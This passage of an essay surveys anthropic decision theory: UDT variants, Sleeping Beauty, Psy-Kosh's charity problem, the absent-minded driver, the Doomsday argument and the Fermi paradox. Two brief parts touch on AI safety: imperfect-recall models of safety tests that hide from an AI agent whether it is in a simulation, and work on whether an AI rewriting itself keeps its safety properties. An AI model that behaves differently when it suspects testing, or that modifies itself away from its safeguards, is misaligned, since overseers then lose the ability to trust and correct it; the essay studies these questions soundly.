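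UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time and ask again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 selects green twice. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that gives more than a 2/3 chance to its other self pressing red should press red too, so both selves may end up pressing red. If the two occasions looked exactly the same, UDT 1.0 would select green, because the agent would be choosing for both at once.

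UDT also applies where nobody has been copied. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent following UDT still pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45.

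A commenter on *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* sorted the problems that UDT is meant to handle into four levels of difficulty. At the first and easiest level, the agent knows where its copies are but not which one it is, and we can treat the situation as a game for one forgetful player. The second level includes counterfactual mugging, where the agent must first work out which parts of the world depend on its decision. The third covers agents with limited reasoning power, and the fourth covers bargaining and conflict between powerful agents. ADT for identical copies belongs to the first level, which is one reason Armstrong can use milder assumptions. When he extends it to agents with different aims, he faces the bargaining problems of the fourth level.

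### Ten people and one donation

The LessWrong commenter Psy-Kosh showed that updating can cause difficulty even when the evidence is less strange than "I exist". Eliezer Yudkowsky had posed a puzzle about copies who wake in green or red rooms. In *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 ordinary people who can discuss their strategy beforehand. Each then draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, and everyone with a green marble must agree for a deal to go ahead.

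A later post, *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, gives a simpler version with definite payoffs. Ten people who want to help the same charity go into separate rooms. A coin toss makes one of them a "decider" on heads and nine of them deciders on tails. Each learns only whether he is a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders all say yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

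Beforehand, the group should plan to say nay, since yea is worth only $550 on average. But a person who learns that he is a decider should be 90% confident of tails. If he assumes that the other deciders will match him, yea seems to be worth $910.

| How the decider calculates | Value of yea | Value of nay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, as a plan for everyone | 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100 = 550 | 700 |
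| After updating, with all deciders matching him | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910 | 700 |
| After updating, with credit shared among deciders | 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 | 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140 |
| After updating, if any others will say yea | 910 | 0.1 × 700 = 70 |
| After updating, if any others will say nay | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 700 |

The 90% probability is correct. One commenter imagined an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random and makes the whole decision alone. She should say yea if she finds a decider, expecting $910, and nay if she doesn't. She averages $805, which is more than the ten could get from any plan. They can't vary their answer as she does, because only deciders get to speak and there is always at least one.

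The decider mistakenly counts the tails world twice. He thinks tails is so likely because that world has nine deciders, and he then also credits himself with the result of all nine choices. If he shares the credit with the other deciders, he counts that world only once, which restores the ratio of 550 to 700. We can also see the mistake by including the half of cases in which he is not a decider. In those cases heads is 90% likely and the policy of saying yea has an expected value of only $190, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550.

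Choosing a different anthropic probability does not help here, although an evidential halfer handled Beauty's coupon correctly. All ten people exist however the coin lands, so halfers and thirders should agree on 90%. The case resembles Conitzer's black and white rooms, where Beauty also went wrong with an undisputed probability. ADT gives the right answer because the ten share a goal, which makes the assumption that all deciders will answer alike self-confirming. Each decider then weighs heads and tails at 1/2. But this leaves ordinary evidence out of the decision, which is a larger step than setting aside anthropic probabilities.

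### Whether an agent can keep its probabilities

An agent can sometimes update and still act on the ex ante optimal policy, the one it would have chosen for all its copies beforehand. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a result of this kind using the absent-minded driver problem. The driver faces two junctions that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving on past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

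Suppose he follows this policy and reasons as a causal thirder. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. Continuing from the first is worth 2, given what he expects to do at the second. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, and leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this holds for every ex ante optimal policy in problems of this kind, and Briggs related both causal thirders and evidential halfers to such policies in 2010. Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that, in a setting where agents have no memory, every optimal UDT policy is also one that a causal thirder could follow.

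The reverse is false, because a causal thirder can also settle on a bad policy. Change the payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first junction, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for continuing past both. The driver should always continue. But suppose he expects always to leave, so he knows he is at the first junction. If he continued now, he would leave at the next one and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. Wei Dai, who raised this case, thought it made the combination of causal decision theory and SIA look crazy. Psy-Kosh's deciders have the same problem. The last two rows of the table show that a causal decider should say whatever he expects the others to say, so a group that expects yea will stay with yea.

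Caspar Oesterheld derived a matching result for evidential decision theory with a version of SSA whose reference class contains only observers with the same evidence. If a world contains n such observers, each gets 1/n of the world's probability, but the agent's choice settles what all n do, so the factors of n and 1/n cancel. In the driver's problem, this gives exactly the policy's value as judged beforehand, so the driver cannot get stuck at the first junction. He could still fail to coordinate with selves who see something different, as in the button game.

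This advantage appears only when an agent can face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that when this cannot happen, causal thirders and these evidential halfers accept exactly the same policies.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the causal thirder's weakness geometrically. She decides whether to deviate once by looking at the slope of expected utility at her current policy. The slope tells her whether a small change would help, but not whether a much better policy lies further away. Policies that pass her test are easier to compute than the best policy overall, which is NP-hard to find (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently). A commercial solver failed to find the best policy on all but tiny problems. On 61 test problems,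 regret matching, a family of methods, found policies that pass the causal test, often orders of magnitude faster than standard methods. Some of these problems model safety tests in which an AI agent must not know whether it is in a simulation or has been in one before.

All these results concern exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend them to agents whose behaviour only partly tracks one's own. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a visible $1,000. A causal decision theorist normally takes both the box and the $1,000. But if she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she is the predictor's simulation of her, taking only the closed box is better in expectation by 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

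In a harder case, the twins Dorothea and Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Theodora wakes twice without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Her chance of cooperating each time rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as Dorothea's rises from 0 to 1. Given the shape of this curve, Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of her at each awakening and usually following the majority. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so as a thirder she gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. The policies that pass the causal test are always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best possible, worth about 2.19. The 36% policy is the worst possible, worth about 1.68, and it passes because the slope of the expected payoff is zero at a minimum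 as well as at a maximum.

Cooper and colleagues find suitable beliefs whenever the other agents' behaviour changes smoothly with one's own. But they prove that the method cannot always work when a tiny change in one agent's policy can make another's behaviour jump. For at least one such problem, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. A theory is reasonable here if it has her give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, think that her choice would affect what that copy does, and give no probability to situations that cannot occur. Even where the method works, Dorothea's probability of being Dorothea depends on how her sister responds to her, so it no longer measures only what she knows about her location.

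Philosophers and physicists still disagree about Beauty's probability. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects the assumption that she should maximise the expected value of her bets and has her maximise long-run growth instead. Under that rule, halfers are open to Dutch books but thirders are not. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the halfer and argues that causal decision theory is wrong for the problem, which leaves thirders open to a Dutch book. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3 by noting that an outsider who came across Beauty awake would lower his probability of heads to 1/3. He is like the outsider who opens a random door, so his probability can be correct without settling how Beauty should bet. Abramowitz and Zhang reach opposite conclusions about Dutch books partly because they pair the probabilities with different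 decision rules, as Armstrong's argument would lead us to expect.

### Agents that can be copied

In his 2014 discussion of selfishness, Armstrong considered a causal decision theorist who values all her own future selves but nobody else's. If she is about to be duplicated, she wants the two duplicates to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above and get 3 each, since both are her future selves. But after the duplication, each duplicate values only her own future, so they both defect and get 2 each. The original therefore has a reason to change herself beforehand, by adopting UDT, making binding commitments or starting to value all copies equally. The argument doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care about her future selves at all, though Armstrong notes that such a person would quickly die.

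Demski and colleagues ask the converse question of when an agent has no reason to change itself. They want to know whether an AI system's safety properties would last if the system could rewrite itself. Their results, which they call preliminary sketches, assume that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Under that assumption, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because it could get the same payoff by choosing the resulting behaviour directly.

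Demski and colleagues find UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, whereas a realistic agent would have to trust later decisions that it cannot yet predict. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent because it considers one decision at a time, but an agent stuck on red in the button game would have good reason to switch to UDT 1.1. To prove that an agent using UDT 1.0 would not modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces such a coordination failure, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

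## What the theory says about doomsday, large universes and alien civilisations

The kinds of anthropic reasoning applied to Sleeping Beauty also lead to startling conclusions about human extinction and the size of the universe. Armstrong tests ADT on these conclusions by turning each into a choice and asking what values would lead someone to make it.

### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than the known dangers suggest. For example, suppose ordinary evidence makes it equally likely that 100 billion or a trillion people will ever live, and you are among the first 100 billion. A random human is certain to be that early if the total is 100 billion, but has a one in ten chance if it is a trillion. SSA therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 1/2 to 10/11. SIA cancels this shift,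 because the larger population gave you ten times as many chances to exist.

Armstrong supposes that an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, Ω people will live in total, and otherwise only ω. An unrelated event Y has the same probability p. An average utilitarian must choose between a coupon that pays £1 on X and one that pays £1 on Y. Since she averages over everyone who ever lives, a pound is worth 1/Ω to her if humanity survives and 1/ω if it doesn't. The X coupon is therefore worth p/Ω, and the Y coupon is worth p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]. If p = 1/2, ω = 1 and Ω = 10, the X coupon is worth 0.05 and the Y coupon 0.275.

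The average utilitarian values the Y coupon 5.5 times as highly as the X coupon. So does a selfish person who accepts the Doomsday argument, since he gives X a probability of 1/11 and Y a probability of 1/2. But the average utilitarian thinks X and Y are equally likely. She values the X coupon less because it pays only when the population is larger, so the money raises the average by less. A total utilitarian with the same beliefs would be indifferent between the coupons. The average utilitarian would be indifferent too if each coupon paid £1 to every person who ever lives, because that would raise the average by £1 whatever the population. Someone convinced that doom was near would still prefer Y. Armstrong therefore treats her choice as a quirk of average utilitarianism and concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the objective risks warrant.

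In 2018 he gave another version, in which a disaster has a 50% chance of ending humanity in ten years. The agent can take a benefit now or a larger one in twenty years. On the ordinary odds, the later benefit must be twice as large to be worth waiting for. For an average utilitarian, it must be 1 + Ω/ω times as large, or 11 times with the numbers above. Armstrong's selfish agent in this example follows the ordinary odds. That seems right, because people in the distant future are not exact copies of us, as Jack and Roger were of each other, so a selfish person has no reason to divide her winnings among them. However, the 2017 paper lists psychological selfishness alongside average utilitarianism as a source of halfer-like behaviour.

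Two of Nick Bostrom's thought experiments work the same way. Adam and Eve want to sleep together without conceiving. A child would lead to billions of descendants, which would make the couple improbably early humans, so SSA implies that conception is almost impossible. If they are average utilitarians, they can ignore the risk without believing that conception is unlikely, because with billions of descendants the harm of an unwanted pregnancy would barely affect the average. In UN++, a world government resolves to create a vast number of people if damaging gamma-ray bursts strike, and SSA implies that the resolution makes the bursts less likely. For an average utilitarian government, the plan makes sense even though it has no effect on the bursts, because if the population grows tenfold, the same amount of pain lowers the average by only a tenth as much.

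### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids the Doomsday argument but has another embarrassing consequence. Bostrom imagined physicists who consider two theories equally likely, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely.

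Armstrong points out that this works only if the larger universe also contains more philosophers in the same position. If each universe has exactly one, the philosopher is a trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe but a trillion times less likely to be the philosopher there. These factors cancel, so SIA gives even odds. Suppose instead that the small universe contains one philosopher and the large one contains N exact copies. Each philosopher can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large.

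A total utilitarian compares one loss of £x with N gains of £(1 − x), so he would pay up to £N/(N + 1) to bet that the universe is large. If N is a trillion, he would risk £1 million to win £1, because only £1 million is lost if the universe is small, while the copies win £1 trillion between them if it is large. He would still take the bet if experiments had shown the large universe to be a thousand times less likely than the small one. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other gamble on a small chance of an enormous gain.

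Wei Dai had already considered a less comfortable version in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*. The experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is large, they will build a power plant that blows up and kills someone. Under UDT, skipping the experiment saves a dollar about a trillion times in the large universe for every person it kills in the small one. Wei Dai compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether torturing one person is better than putting dust specks in the eyes of a huge number of people. A total utilitarian who adds up small benefits must skip the experiment, and many people would find that as hard to accept as the philosopher's belief.

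According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he doesn't care what his copies win. Armstrong suggests that we usually picture the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as sharing a goal with her other selves. This might explain why 2/3 seems reasonable for her and a trillion to one seems absurd for him.

But the odds are even only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. Armstrong's table of the two kinds of selfishness implies different odds for a physically selfish philosopher, although he does not draw this conclusion. If any of the N possible philosophers might be the one in the small universe, each has only a 1/N chance of existing there to suffer the loss.

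| What the philosopher cares about | Expected result in the small universe | Result in the large universe | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | N(1 − x) | £N/(N + 1) |
| Himself, psychologically | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Himself, physically | −x/N | 1 − x | £N/(N + 1) |

With N = 2, the physically selfish agent's price is the familiar 2/3. With N = 1 trillion, he accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian because he is indifferent to losses in universes where he does not exist, which covers nearly all the ways the small universe could have turned out. Multiplied winnings cannot explain his bet, since he cares about only one set of winnings. But anyone actually considering the bet exists and will pay for it himself if the universe is small, so the paradox survives for one kind of selfish agent.

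In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), Beluga argued for a selfish price of 2/3 but conceded that the same reasoning seems to commit selfish agents to extreme bets on a huge universe. Beluga did not think this was a very strong objection, but put off explaining why.

Halfers, who reason with SSA, have no advantage here, as an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows. He considers two theories that both put Earth at the unique centre of the universe, but one universe has a trillion times as many observers as the other. SIA is neutral between them, because each theory implies only one planet in our position. SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, because a random observer there is a trillion times as likely to be at the centre. Under ADT, total utilitarians would bet at even odds, while average utilitarians would accept odds of up to a trillion to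 one on the smaller universe, because each pound raises the average a trillion times as much there.

### Early and late filters

SIA leads to its own doomsday argument. The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations, although the observable universe contains billions of trillions of stars. One explanation is a Great Filter, some obstacle that stops almost every planet from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter might be early, if life or intelligence rarely evolves, or late, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA favours a late filter, because many more civilisations would then reach our stage.

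Armstrong's 2018 version of this puzzle is a choice between doing some good now, such as by donating mosquito nets, and doing more good in twenty years. The filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is early, there are ω civilisations at our stage and they face no danger. If it is late, there are Ω, and each has a 99% chance of extinction in ten years. A total utilitarian assumes that her counterparts in all these civilisations choose as she does, so she values a benefit of 1 now at ω/2 + Ω/2 and a later benefit of size B at B(ω/2 + Ω/200).

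If Ω = 100ω, she should wait only if the later benefit is at least 50.5 times as large. The objective probability that our civilisation survives is 0.505, so if she used that alone, the later benefit would need to be only about twice as large. As Ω grows, her threshold approaches 100. She should therefore favour near-term giving much more strongly than the objective risk alone would justify.

This model compares gifts of a fixed size and leaves out gifts that make extinction less likely. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, argues that the effect roughly cancels for people who think most value lies in the far future. If no civilisation ever leaves its solar system, there may be vastly more civilisations like ours making the same decision, but each has a correspondingly smaller future to influence. The effect doesn't cancel for a donor who cares only about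 people and animals alive today, which is closer to Armstrong's mosquito net example. Such a donor loses little if humanity never leaves the solar system, so the extra copies of her decision still count in full.

### Sharing the universe

Finnveden also uses ADT and SIA to estimate how much of the universe other civilisations will occupy. The calculation assumes total consequentialism (more good is better in direct proportion), a very large but finite universe, and probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light. If life is common, there are more copies of us and our decisions have more effect. But if it is too common, another civilisation should have reached our galaxy already. Finnveden estimates that about 17 quadrillion planets could have produced a civilisation in time to reach us.

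These considerations have opposite effects, and together they leave a narrow range for the chance that an Earth-like planet produces an intergalactic civilisation. The median, weighted by the number of copies, is about 4 in 10¹⁷. Finnveden started with a deliberately pessimistic assumption, a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, but the anthropic weighting outweighed it.

In simulations based on these weights, other civilisations have on average already taken 95% of the space Earth's descendants could reach by the time those descendants arrive. Of the remaining 5%, others would eventually have colonised 64% without us, and 36% would have stayed empty. Under different assumptions about travel, planet formation and the pace of evolution, the 64% figure ranges from 49% to 81%.

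This affects the value of preventing extinction, because if humanity dies out, alien civilisations will use much of the space it would have had. Someone who values those civilisations as highly as ours should give extinction prevention only 36% of the value it would have if they gave alien civilisations no value. If alien civilisations do as much harm as ours does good, the figure is 164%. Work that improves the quality of our future keeps its full value in either case. Finnveden's examples are spreading good values and aligning AI, which counts because an unaligned AI would probably colonise space too.

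A person who accepts SIA should expect to meet these aliens. A total utilitarian who follows ADT can think that we are probably alone and still act as if we are not, because her decisions have more effect if life is common. Finnveden treats the two approaches as equivalent in practice, but a commenter on the study pointed out a difference. Under one theory, life is certain on Earth and absent everywhere else. Under another, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes life on Earth certain. ADT favours the second if people on very different planets reason as we do, since their decisions are then linked to ours.

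Tristan Cook extended this work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). "Grabby" civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. Cook weights each possible world by its prior probability, the number of our copies whose civilisations become grabby, and the resources those civilisations end up with. Total utilitarians should act as if there will be about 40 grabby civilisations in a region the size of the one we can still affect, and give a weight of 0.2% to our being alone in the observable universe. Average utilitarians divide this weighting by the resources of all grabby civilisations, as a stand-in for population. They should give our being alone a weight of 70%, 89% or 94%, depending on how hard they initially thought it was for intelligent life to evolve.

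These weights also depend on what civilisations do when they meet. If a winner-takes-all war is likely enough, total utilitarians should act as if we are alone, because they have less to gain in worlds with rivals. Average utilitarians should act as if there are many other civilisations if trade is profitable enough. In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, the average utilitarian result also depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

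*Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* observes that Finnveden weights worlds by the number of our exact copies, while Cook also counts the resources their descendants will control. ADT permits both methods and others, such as counting approximate copies, whose civilisations appeared at a different time from ours, or counting only the few people who will shape what a civilisation does in space. So even if we accept ADT and total utilitarianism, we still have to decide whose choices are linked to ours and how much those choices can affect.

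### Infinitely many observers

Finnveden has to assume a finite universe because SSA and SIA both break down when there are infinitely many observers. SIA can fail even if every theory is finite. A commenter on *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* imagined an endless list of theories, each half as probable as the one before but with a trillion times as many observers. SIA makes each theory 500 billion times as likely as the one before, so the probabilities cannot be made to add up to 1.

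Armstrong claims that ADT still works if the agents' utilities are bounded or if they have a finite number of options. Bounded utility keeps every expected value finite, but a total utilitarian's utility is unbounded, because each additional happy person adds as much as the last. Having finitely many options does not seem to be enough on its own. For example, infinitely many Beauties might wake on heads and infinitely many on tails, each with only two options, to buy the coupon at 60p or refuse it. For a total utilitarian, buying then brings an infinite loss on heads and an infinite gain on tails, and their average is undefined.

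Finnveden knows of only one anthropic theory that might handle infinite cases well, and simply extends the finite results to them. Cook thinks the universe is probably infinite, and that some ways of modifying total utilitarianism to handle an infinite universe make it behave more like average utilitarianism. Total and average utilitarianism gave very different weights to the possibility that we are alone, so the choice of modification could reverse the practical advice.

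### What is left to believe

Wei Dai wrote in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". ADT does the same, so it resolves a puzzle only for people who are comfortable with the ethics. One commenter on the post noted that an expected-utility maximiser who accepts SIA must run a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar, so anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to doubt SIA. Another warned that linking ethics to anthropic reasoning could spread ethical mistakes to beliefs about the world. Armstrong accepts the conversion. He attributes the oddity of the SSA puzzles to average utilitarianism and regards the total utilitarian's bets as reasonable.

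A later critic told Wei Dai that UDT mostly hides the problem. Someone who is repeatedly split into copies will remember seeing outcomes with some frequency, and the critic thought there should be a fact about what that frequency will be. Wei Dai answered with a game. In each round, a person called A becomes three people, and each guesses whether he is A. For every correct guess, a new copy eats a cake, and then everyone except A is deleted. The survivor remembers being A every time, but the copies get twice as much cake if they always guess that they are not A. The critic replied that deleting people to change the frequency was cheating, and that only a third of all those who learn their labels are A, which brings back the old disagreement about whom to count.

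Carlsmith, who defends SIA and is willing to accept its implication in the presumptuous philosopher case, argues that we should not discard the question of belief. Anthropic reasoning seems to be about what we can learn from a certain kind of evidence. Selfish people and causal decision theorists can still wonder whether the Doomsday argument is right, and it does not help them to hear that the question would not matter if they had different values and a different decision theory. But if Carlsmith adopts an updateless theory to keep his actions consistent, he may end up acting like someone who rejects SIA, which Carl Shulman compared to being a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy.

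Armstrong's general answer is that frequencies, calibration and Dutch books fail to single out a correct anthropic probability. This is persuasive where there are copies or amnesia, but the Doomsday argument involves neither. Humanity will either survive or not, and even an average utilitarian needs to know p to price her coupons. ADT takes p from ordinary evidence and does not adjust it for how early we were born, but defenders of the Doomsday argument think we should. Armstrong shows that values alone can produce the behaviour the argument seems to recommend, but not that the argument's probability is wrong.

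ADT may also mean giving up more ordinary beliefs. Finnveden, who thinks the theory is correct, notes that a scientist who follows its most extreme form never learns anything if the universe is large enough to contain copies of her hallucinating every possible result. She should still act as if she had learned from an experiment, because more of her copies see a given result in worlds where that result is common.

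lackofcheese agreed that anthropic probabilities are a suspect guide to decisions, but thought this left open how strongly a person should expect to have a particular experience. Armstrong often wondered whether that question had any meaning. He asked what someone should expect if her copies will later merge, and recalled Yudkowsky's imaginary two-dimensional beings, which can be glued together or pulled apart. It is hard to say whether gluing two identical ones together should change what either expects to see. lackofcheese found such cases confusing too, but agreed with Manfred that confusion about a question is not sufficient reason to call it meaningless.
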